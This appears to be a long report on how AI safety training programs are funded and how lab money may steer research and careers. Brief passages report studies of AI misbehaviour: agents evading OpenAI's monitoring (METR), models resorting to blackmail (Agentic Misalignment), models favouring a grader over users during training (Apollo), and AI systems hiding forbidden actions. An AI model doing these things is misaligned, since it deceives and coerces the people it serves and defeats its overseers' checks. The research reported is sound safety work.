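| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent grants | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | | About $17 million | About $53 million |

Many of these figures are guesses. The bulletin's editors warn that some money appears in two rows, for example when one funder gives to another. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is especially uncertain because, by November 1, the Foundation had still not published a list of the safety grants it said in June that it was finalising. Coefficient Giving has allocated its $1 billion to catastrophic risks in general. Its public database showed about $287 million for 2026 by mid-October, and three large grants not listed there add at least $240 million, so a little over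 half of the billion can be accounted for.

With those cautions, the rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%. Without the OpenAI Foundation, it would still fall to 62%, so other philanthropists account for more than half of the change.

Some of this variety is only apparent, because the funders share a donor. For years, the SFF distributed Tallinn's money. In 2026, Moskovitz became its second donor and gave $29 million of the $63 million that the fund recommended in its main round. He also donates to Lightcone Commons. A program with grants from Coefficient Giving, the SFF and Lightcone Commons would seem to have three funders but could be relying on Moskovitz for most of the money.

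The table leaves out what the labs spend on their own fellowships. Anthropic's program has probably cost $15 million to $20 million a year, about 1% of the table's 2026 total. That total covers all of AI safety, most of which isn't training. Anthropic's spending is large compared with the $20.9 million that MATS received in 2025, so the labs matter much more to the supply of training places than to the field's finances.

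The labs have also had almost no part in restoring the small grants that dried up after FTX collapsed. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has made 1,276 grants, nearly all of them in 2026. They total $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200 each. It also offers career changers up to $200,000 and decides in 12 days on average. The SFF now gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to make quick grants, a system very similar to the Future Fund's regrantors.

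Newcomers are much better off than they were in 2023, but the improvement still depends heavily on one source of money. BlueDot has raised $71 million in total, at least $25.6 million of it from Coefficient Giving. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving also closed its own grant program for career changers and sent the applicants to BlueDot.

These grants can be interrupted for reasons other than a lack of money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many independent researchers in earlier years, closed in August 2026. Its managers said this was partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals and some other kinds of recipient. A large donation from a lab might not have fixed that friction. The fund had given only $1.2 million in 2025, down from $5 million or $6 million a year, and its successor had published no grants by November.

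### When a second funder helps

An organisation with one main donor can have very uneven finances. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, uses tax filings to show that the nonprofit Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, drawing on its reserves. Coefficient Giving awarded it $36.6 million in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Part of the 2024 drop may be accounting, since a nonprofit can record a multi-year grant in the year a donor promises it, but few organisations could plan around income this uneven.

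Whether a second funder would help depends on how large its share is and on whether it tends to cut back at the same time as the first. A formula from finance makes this precise. Suppose two funders supply shares w₁ and w₂ of a budget. Each funder's giving has the same volatility, s, which is the typical size of its yearly swing. The correlation, r, is 0 if the swings are unrelated and 1 if the funders always move together. The volatility of the whole budget is then:

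s × √(w₁² + w₂² + 2·w₁·w₂·r)

Suppose a program gets 70% of its money from one funder and 30% from another, with s at 40%. If the two are unrelated, the sum under the root is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, which has a square root of about 0.76. The budget's volatility is then about 30%, a quarter less than with one funder. If r is 0.8, the last term adds 0.336, and the volatility is about 38%.

| Second funder | Correlation | Volatility of the budget |
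|---|---|---|
| None | | 40% |
| Gives 30% | 0 | 30% |
| Gives 30% | 0.8 | 38% |
| Gives 4% | 0 | 38% |
| Gives 30%, with twice the volatility | 0.8 | 49% |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has enough years of data to measure the real volatilities or correlations. In the third and fourth rows, a funder that gives 30% and whose giving mostly rises and falls with the main donor's provides about as much protection as an unrelated funder that gives 4%. MATS got about 4% of its 2025 cash from outside Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, so it had at most the protection shown in the fourth row.

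The last row uses a version of the formula that allows the two funders' volatilities to differ. When the second funder is both erratic and closely tied to the first, the program's budget is less steady than if one funder had paid for everything. This is a real possibility with a lab, given how quickly OpenAI's priorities changed in 2024. But the calculation assumes that the total budget stays the same. If the lab's money is added to what the program already had, the program can't end up poorer than before unless it has hired staff or rented a building that it can't afford without the extra money.

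Losing a funder altogether is a different risk from a bad year. If each of two unrelated funders has a one in ten chance of leaving in a given year, the program has a one in a hundred chance of losing both that year and about a one in five chance of losing at least one. A program with two funders would still need reserves, because the second funder makes a total loss of funding less likely but partial cuts more frequent.

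### Fortunes that depend on AI companies

Funding from labs and from philanthropists could largely rise and fall together, because many of the philanthropists made their money in technology and some own parts of the labs.

Moskovitz and Tuna were among Anthropic's earliest investors. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so we can't tell how much the stake matters for training. A fall in Anthropic's shares would reduce what the nonprofit can give, but that would make little difference to the field unless the nonprofit pays for AI safety.

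The couple's Facebook fortune, which supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money, depends less on Anthropic. It is still exposed to AI because Meta, Facebook's parent company, is also spending heavily on AI models, though it is unclear how much of the fortune is still in Meta shares.

Coefficient Giving has also limited its exposure. By default, it and Good Ventures will donate any shares they get from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. The foundation announced the arrangement in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The main purpose is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work free of a financial interest, but the arrangement also means that a crash in those shares would reduce funding for nets rather than for AI safety. The policy applies to future investments, so it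 doesn't show what happened to the old Anthropic stake.

Tallinn's position is less clear because no figure for his current holding has turned up. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says he led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021 and is an observer on its board. The essay is not fully reliable, since it gives $336 million as both Coefficient Giving's total for AI safety and its total for all causes. If Tallinn kept much of what he bought, the SFF's budget is probably more sensitive to Anthropic's share price than Coefficient Giving's is.

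The newest donors depend almost completely on the value of lab shares. When Anthropic published its filing to go public on October 26, 2026, its seven founders held about $99 billion in shares at the last private price, which made their pledge to give away 80% worth about $79 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). By the time Anthropic sold its first public shares on November 18, the pledge was worth $112 billion (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). This increase of about 40% in 23 days came entirely from the higher share price.

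Lab money can fall as easily as it rises. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) tracks three other sources of money: a fund to which Anthropic has given 5% of its shares, the shares its staff have pledged, and the company's matching contributions. They were worth an estimated $156 billion on the first day of trading and about $144 billion two trading days later. The $12 billion difference is 12 times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on catastrophic risks in 2026. The founders' pledges are also not legally binding, and are described in the filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

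The Next Web argues from this that the budget for checking AI companies will shrink when there is most reason to check them. The budget probably would shrink, but it is easy to exaggerate by how much. If Anthropic's shares lost 80% of their value, the $144 billion would become about $29 billion, and a thousandth of that would still be more than MATS received in 2025. Training costs so little compared with these fortunes that a crash would matter less than whether the donors choose to fund training at all.

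A crash would do more damage if programs had already expanded to fit the boom. BlueDot grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months, plans to reach about 50 within a year, and is building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200 people. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* of preparing for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028, partly because the AI boom seemed likely to bring in new donors. But Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, quotes him as saying that Coefficient Giving has "basically no idea" what to expect, because the donors are individuals who will decide separately. Expanding may still be right, since good applicants would otherwise go without places, but it makes the programs more vulnerable than their present income suggests.

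Borrowing could spread the damage further. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to reach others. Circular financing is, roughly, when suppliers invest in the companies that buy from them. According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, and put their debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. In the week before the report came out, companies on the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in value, though share prices then partly recovered.

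The Bank was writing about the financial system and did not discuss charity. But if lenders pulled back, labs would have less to spend on fellowships at the same time as donors' shares fell. Labs might also hire fewer people, which would hurt fellows who had counted on a job there. This suggests that the correlation between lab funding and money from the field's newer donors is well above zero, and that the correlation between lab funding and MATS's current funding is lower.

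Money from governments and from donors with no stake in technology would diversify the field's funding more than money from another lab would. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and says no single donor dominates its funding. FAR.AI already has a more mixed set of supporters than MATS, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the SFF and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology among its supporters.

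### Promises that last more than a year

A lab could reduce this risk by committing money to a program in advance, in a contract that doesn't depend on the next budget review. No lab seems to have done this for safety training, and the multi-year commitments come from philanthropists instead. Coefficient Giving has given MATS a two-year grant and BlueDot a three-year one. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years for people and young organisations working on AI safety.

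In October 2026, Nvidia committed five years of computing power, which it valued at $250 million, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. No lab has promised to support a training program for that long, but Nvidia's commitment covers computing, not salaries or mentors. Nvidia also mainly sells chips, so it isn't a frontier lab in the usual sense.

Anthropic has made large commitments to other causes. It pledged $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits through 2027 and $150 million to Claude Corps, a fellowship that will place 1,000 early-career workers in nonprofits to help those organizations use AI. Claude Corps doesn't train safety researchers, and Anthropic's pledge to it is about six times what the company's safety fellowship has probably cost so far.

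The 5% fund could easily pay for training, but Anthropic hasn't said that it will. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups, such as workers affected by AI. It describes AI safety research as work Anthropic does inside the company. There is no timetable for spending the money, and Anthropic says it will publish more about how the fund will work.

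The next year should be a fairly good test. MATS's two-year grant from Coefficient Giving runs out around the middle of 2027. Many of Anthropic's employees will be able to sell or give away most of their shares that spring, while the founders may have to wait until November. If MATS then signs multi-year agreements with several unrelated donors, it will be much more secure than it is now. If the new donors all give through Coefficient Giving, MATS may have more money but would still depend on one organisation's decision to renew.

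### Do the labs outbid everyone else?

Lab money could also make independent programs less steady by drawing away the people they need. Anthropic has long paid $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, while MATS will pay $6,400 a month from January 2027.

Anthropic's $16,700 a month is about two and a half times MATS's new stipend, but MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. Kidd's estimate that each extra fellow costs $40,800 limits how much those benefits can be worth. MATS's summer 2026 terms included a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute, which leaves $13,800 for everything else, or about $5,000 a month. Adding all of that to the new stipend gives $11,400 a month, so Anthropic's figure is at least 45% higher, unless MATS's costs have risen a lot.

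There is little sign that this has left MATS short of good fellows. In summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and listed 120 fellows. If both figures are right, nearly everyone accepted, even though Anthropic was paying about three times MATS's stipend. MATS may have replaced some people who declined, and the strongest candidates may have applied only to Anthropic. But many applicants probably don't see the programs as alternatives, since they can go to MATS first and apply to Anthropic later with a paper and a good reference.

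MATS has nevertheless raised its terms quickly. For autumn 2026, it offered fellows a stipend of $5,000 a month and a compute budget of $8,000 a month. For the next cohort, it raised the stipend to $6,400 and doubled the compute budget for technical projects to $16,000, slightly more than Anthropic's. This looks like a response to the labs, though MATS may just have had more money to spend. Fellows benefit, but each place costs more, so a donor's grant pays for fewer of them. Paying 300 fellows a year an extra $1,400 a month for about three months each would cost about $1.3 million.

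Competition for experienced staff may be more disruptive. In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation hired Michael Belinsky, who had led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Sciences was due to announce the results of two safety funding calls that summer but had announced neither by November 1. His departure may be unrelated to the delay. But only a few dozen people make grants in this field, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, so a new funder that hires from an existing one can slow that funder's grants before making many of its own.

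### If AI systems do the research

Labs may also come to need fewer fellows. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), AI agents worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. They reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

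This is close to what many fellows do. A typical fellowship project takes a few months, uses publicly available models, and aims for a measurable result. Mentors have limited time, and one who can supervise either a fellow or a group of agents may reasonably choose the agents. A lab that sees its fellowship mainly as a way to get research done would then have good reason to shrink the program.

There are two reasons to expect a slower change. First, the failures in the experiment were already well understood, but much of safety research is working out what the problem is. In *TASTE*, Anthropic's fellows found that models did worse than people at choosing between research proposals. Second, labs also use fellowships to find employees, and they will want people who can direct the agents and notice when their results are wrong.

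Neither lab has cut back yet. After the August results, Anthropic raised the stipend for its economics and policy fellows, and OpenAI began its pilot in September. But if a fellow with a team of agents can do the work of several people, a lab might pay each fellow more and accept fewer. The size of the 2027 cohorts would be better evidence than the stipend.

Independent programs are somewhat protected from this, because philanthropists pay MATS to bring people into the field rather than to complete a particular lab's projects. But MATS relies on labs for some of its mentors and for many of the jobs its alumni want. If the labs needed far fewer junior researchers, many alumni could struggle to find those jobs even if donors kept funding every MATS place.

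## Does lab money steer research and careers?

Many new safety researchers hope to work at a frontier lab, so a lab can influence them without attaching conditions to its money. Labs clearly affect what their fellows study and where they work afterwards. It is much harder to tell whether fellows avoid criticising the labs, and no known survey of fellows covers the question.

### What fellows study

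Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise topics for their fellowships. The table compares these topics with what the independent organisations MATS and GovAI offer. GovAI is a research nonprofit that studies how to govern AI.

| Topic | Anthropic lists it | OpenAI lists it | Independent programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising AI systems | Yes | Yes | MATS |
| Resistance to hostile inputs | Yes | Yes | MATS |
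| Interpretability | Yes | No | MATS |
| AI welfare | Yes | No | MATS |
| Privacy and ethics | No | Yes | No separate MATS track |
| Economics or policy | Yes | No | MATS and GovAI |
| Compute governance | No | No | MATS |
| Agent foundations | No | No | MATS |

The labs' lists are only examples, so a "no" doesn't mean a lab would refuse the topic. But a fellow needs a mentor, and a topic that no mentor has listed is probably difficult to pursue. When Anthropic launched its program, it illustrated several topics with earlier papers, some by its own staff. This gave applicants a fairly clear idea of what the company's researchers liked.

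Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make choices. MATS includes it in a theory track for problems that will still matter when AI is far more capable. The labs may leave it out because it rarely produces a result in four or five months. Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips it needs. A lab has a more direct reason to avoid this subject, since the research could lead to limits on how the lab buys and uses chips. But the lab may just lack a mentor in the subject.

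The most important gap is that neither lab invites fellows to study the labs themselves, for example whether a company keeps its safety promises or who can overrule its executives. An independent program can leave room for such work without planning it. GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) describes the organisation's seasonal fellowships as a chance for fellows to do a governance project "of their choice".

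Independent programs favour many of the same topics as the labs, which could mean the labs have picked good ones. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Pranjal Garg collected the public projects and mentor streams of four independent programs (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and tagged each by theme. He treats every project as a bet on what research will matter. The collection is a good way to see what the field trains people to do, but it can't show what independent programs would choose without lab influence, because lab staff mentor at MATS and bring their own projects.

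Interpretability shows how a lab's priorities can spread. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and seven co-authors wrote that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models, towards problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team now prefers work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda and Lindsey have both mentored at MATS, so the change will probably reach newcomers who have never taken a lab's money.

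Lindsey gives good reasons for it. Anthropic's newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what a model writes. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take, and somebody has to find out why. An independent researcher could easily have reached the same conclusion. But if both teams do less long-term work, somebody else will have to train and pay the people who want to do it.

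Published research shows a similar tilt. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues compared 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that arise after release, such as bias. These were the companies' own papers, so they are only indirect evidence about fellows, and OpenAI's fellowship partly departs from the trend by including privacy and ethics.

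### Who gets in

One worry is that a lab will prefer applicants who already agree with it. Anthropic's interest in finding future recruits could deter some of its critics from applying, but its technical tests reveal very little about an applicant's opinion of the company. Nobody outside the company can compare the applicants it accepts with those it rejects.

Nanda, a Google DeepMind employee, also selects fellows for his own stream at MATS. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*, a listing for his 2025 round, applicants had to spend 12 to 20 hours on a research task and send in a write-up. About 32 would then join a paid five-week online phase, and the best eight or so would go on to 12 weeks of research in Berkeley.

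This is less troubling than it sounds. Nanda's stream was open to people of all backgrounds, and judging a piece of work is probably fairer than relying on references from well-known people. Any mentor, inside or outside a lab, will tend to pick people who like the mentor's kind of research. MATS can limit this effect by having around 100 mentors from many organisations, which a lab running its own fellowship can't easily do.

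### Where fellows work afterwards

More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows have joined the company to work on safety. Alumni of independent programs seem to go to a wider range of places. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, covers 647 current and former fellows of nine independent programs who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. About 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. That would leave at most 40% of alumni doing safety work anywhere else, including labs, universities and governments. The analysis also estimates that about 4.5% worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

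These figures are rough, since the author produced them quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement about which jobs counted as safety work. The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of the programs' participants, and people who left the field have less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship on their profiles. If none of the missing people work in safety, which is very unlikely, the true share would be 27% to 40% instead of 80%.

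The comparison with Anthropic is also uneven. Four of the nine programs (GovAI, Talos, IAPS and Tarbell) mainly prepare people for policy work or journalism, and they supply 213 of the 647 profiles. Few of these people would have wanted a research job at a lab, whereas Anthropic's fellows applied to a company knowing that it might hire them. Anthropic has the names needed for a fairer test, which would compare how many of its fellows later worked at a lab with how many of the applicants who only just missed a place did.

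The movement into labs can also reinforce itself. Nina Panickssery worked under an Anthropic mentor at MATS in 2023, joined Anthropic afterwards, and has since mentored MATS fellows. Her career shows the program working as intended, but if many good fellows follow the same path, a larger share of the next generation's mentors will come from labs.

Whether this is a problem depends on where safety researchers do the most good. The best argument for working inside a lab is access to its models. Lindsey's team can examine what happens inside Anthropic's models during training and use, which an outsider usually can't do with a closed model. An employee may also be able to get a flaw fixed before the lab releases the model. If advanced AI arrives soon, whether a lab uses a safety idea could matter more than how good the idea is.

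The counterargument is that companies need outsiders to check them. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR reported several ways an AI agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, but it now does so for its most capable models. OpenAI's own staff could have found these gaps, but the public would have been much less likely to hear about them.

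METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to do this, so the two kinds of work depend on each other to some extent. Losing staff to labs is a greater danger for outside scrutiny because the organisations that do it are small. Apollo Research has six people on its latest project at OpenAI, so a lab that hired two of them would take a third of the team. Hundreds of people now finish fellowships each year, so Anthropic can hire 50 to 70 without emptying the field. It would be more worrying if labs consistently hired the best fellows.

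### Do fellows hold back?

A fellow who wants a job, a reference or another grant has reason to be careful. In the analysis of LinkedIn profiles, 72 of the 647 people did another fellowship afterwards, so some fellows have to look for support again within months.

Fellows have still published results that make their funder's models look bad. The best example is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues reported that models from several labs resorted to blackmail. In one test, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both did so in 96% of trials, and the OpenAI and xAI models in the comparison did so in 80%.

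This is good evidence that Anthropic lets fellows publish unflattering results about its models, but weaker evidence that fellows can criticise the company, because the experiment supports Anthropic's long-standing argument that advanced AI could be dangerous. Anthropic even describes the result when it advertises the fellowship. Stronger evidence would be a fellow's paper showing that Anthropic had broken a safety promise or released a model too early.

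No paper of that kind by a lab-funded fellow has turned up. Fellows may be censoring themselves, but a simpler explanation is that lab staff pitch and supervise the projects, so few fellows would get the chance to write such a paper and labs would have little need to censor results.

Organisations that depend on a lab for access have been fairly outspoken. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that its joint work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning goes on, and can also favour them over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI gave Apollo more access afterwards, so such criticism doesn't automatically end a relationship. But a 24-year-old looking for a first job is in a much weaker position than Apollo, an established organisation with several funders.

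There is no known case of a lab blocking a fellow's paper. The closest evidence concerns employees. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher reviews of research papers, including a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI that it considered strategically important. One employee told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to Google DeepMind said it did not block papers about security flaws. Fellows mostly use public models, so they probably face fewer such restrictions.

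People who already work at a lab face a bigger risk. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, and that they then said publicly they feared the company was backing away from a promise to outside evaluators. Their criticism came after they lost their jobs, so it can't have been the reason for the firings. But a fellow who hopes to work at OpenAI could still find the story discouraging.

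### What happens in other fields

Medicine has much better data on how sponsors affect research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report results that favoured the product and 34% more likely to draw favourable conclusions. If 50 out of 100 other studies reported favourable results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

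The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual measures of quality and did better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The difference in results may therefore come from things those measures don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative or leaving bad results unpublished.

The closest parallel in AI is a test of a company's own model that the company can use to justify a release. Most fellowship projects are different. A fellow who develops a new way to trace a model's reasoning isn't trying to show that a particular product is safe, and a lab can benefit from learning about a flaw early. So it would be wrong to assume a 27% bias in fellows' papers. But the finding about quality is relevant to all of them. Lab-funded papers could be well done and still mislead readers if the labs fund only certain questions or publish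 only certain answers.

Research on company funding in AI mostly measures how much attention papers receive. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (2025), Max Gnewuch and colleagues studied about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers met the study's threshold for high citation rates, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another.

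Companies may fund stronger researchers or give them more computing power, so the study doesn't show that the money distorted any results. But it suggests that a field can drift towards companies' interests even when every paper is honest. The study covers AI research in general and ends before the labs began their safety fellowships, so it provides no direct evidence on whether fellows hold back.

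### Philanthropists have interests too

Funders outside the labs also have opinions about which research matters, so it would be unfair to compare the labs with a neutral funder. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures pay for nearly all of MATS, and a researcher who disagrees with their priorities has few other large funders to approach.

The people who pay for MATS also have ties to the AI companies. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company himself in 2025. A fellow who wanted to write a harsh critique of Anthropic might reasonably wonder how these funders would react.

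Still, a philanthropist has less power over any one researcher than a lab does. Coefficient Giving can refuse a grant, and some of its staff can refuse to mentor, but a lab can do both and can also refuse a job or access to its models. More importantly, the lab itself often needs studying. Coefficient Giving loses little if a MATS fellow shows that an OpenAI model is unsafe, whereas OpenAI might have to delay a product.

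The labs will probably fund a good deal of useful technical work, because they need it themselves, but they have much less reason to train people to investigate them. That is the strongest argument for keeping independent funding, even if the labs offered to pay for all training. Philanthropists likewise have less reason to fund research critical of themselves, and the best remedy is to have more philanthropists funding the field.

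### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI has agreed to written protections for some outside researchers. On November 16, 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine parts of its safety work from the inside. They are experienced evaluators, so this is not a training program, but like fellows, they need a company's cooperation to study its models.

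*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. From early December, Transluce will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff can read models' raw reasoning and records of earlier training and test runs.

| | Transluce at OpenAI | Published terms of the labs' fellowships |
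|---|---|---|
| Pay | None, though OpenAI covers compute and equipment | Stipend and compute from the lab |
| Who chooses the people | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval | The lab |
| Who controls the text | Transluce | No stated rule, and a mentor may be a co-author |
| What the company can keep out | Confidential information, and all results on internal-only models | Not stated |
| Right to reveal restrictions | Yes | Not stated |
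| Where disputes go | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee | Not stated |

Apollo has another protection. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any removals affected its conclusions. This right may be worth more than it seems, because readers will know if a company cuts out important evidence.

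The terms also have a serious gap, because Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, but readers may never learn what it was. Transluce will at least give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee oversees the company's safety work, although the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success.

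Many critics compared the pilot with Sam Altman's September promise that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three fired employees, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

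OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees it hadn't already approved. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but he thinks the pilot clearly falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that the access is not comparable to an employee's.

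The pilot also falls short of what researchers had asked for. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that September, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The pilot gives Transluce six weeks and Apollo four months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for access equivalent to an employee's, but Apollo accepted less seven weeks later. That was probably sensible, since some access is better than none, but it shows that the lab has the stronger bargaining position.

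OpenAI decides how much access assessors get, which could also affect what they write. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027. An assessor that hopes for more access next time has a reason to soften its criticism now, even if it takes no money. The promise to list every request that OpenAI refuses is a partial safeguard, because OpenAI would find it harder to punish a critical assessor by quietly denying access.

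Goodfire's role is less independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but readers still need to know about such talks. OpenAI's rules for the assessments cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually require people to wait before moving between a company and the organisation checking it.

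### Protections that would suit a fellowship

A lab could easily copy several of these terms into its fellowship. The most useful would be a written right to publish, with a few listed exceptions such as trade secrets and dangerous information, and a right to say when the lab had used an exception. Fellows could also disclose in their papers whether they had applied for a job at a lab whose models they studied. A cooling-off period makes less sense for fellows, because it would stop a lab from hiring the people it had just trained.

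Labs could also publicly list every fellowship project when it starts, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. Since 2005, many leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before it began, which makes it easier to notice when results never appear. Up to about a third of Anthropic's fellows have not published their work. Most of the unpublished projects are probably unfinished or unsuccessful, but a public list would let others check whether they had anything else in common.

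Letting an outside body choose the recipients would loosen a lab's control more, but the lab would also give up more. The Alignment Project shows that companies will sometimes contribute to a fund when another body runs the selection. For training, a lab could pay MATS for 50 places and let MATS match the fellows with mentors from any organisation. Few labs are likely to volunteer, because they would lose their first look at possible recruits, one of the main benefits of running a fellowship.

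A program can also limit how much it takes from any one donor, but a strict limit would do great damage now. In 2025, MATS raised only about $0.8 million from funders other than Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. If those two together had been limited to half of its cash, MATS would have had about $1.7 million instead of $20.9 million. A limit on lab money alone is more realistic. If MATS let labs supply up to 20% of its cash, it could have accepted about $5 million from them in 2025 on top of everything else it received.
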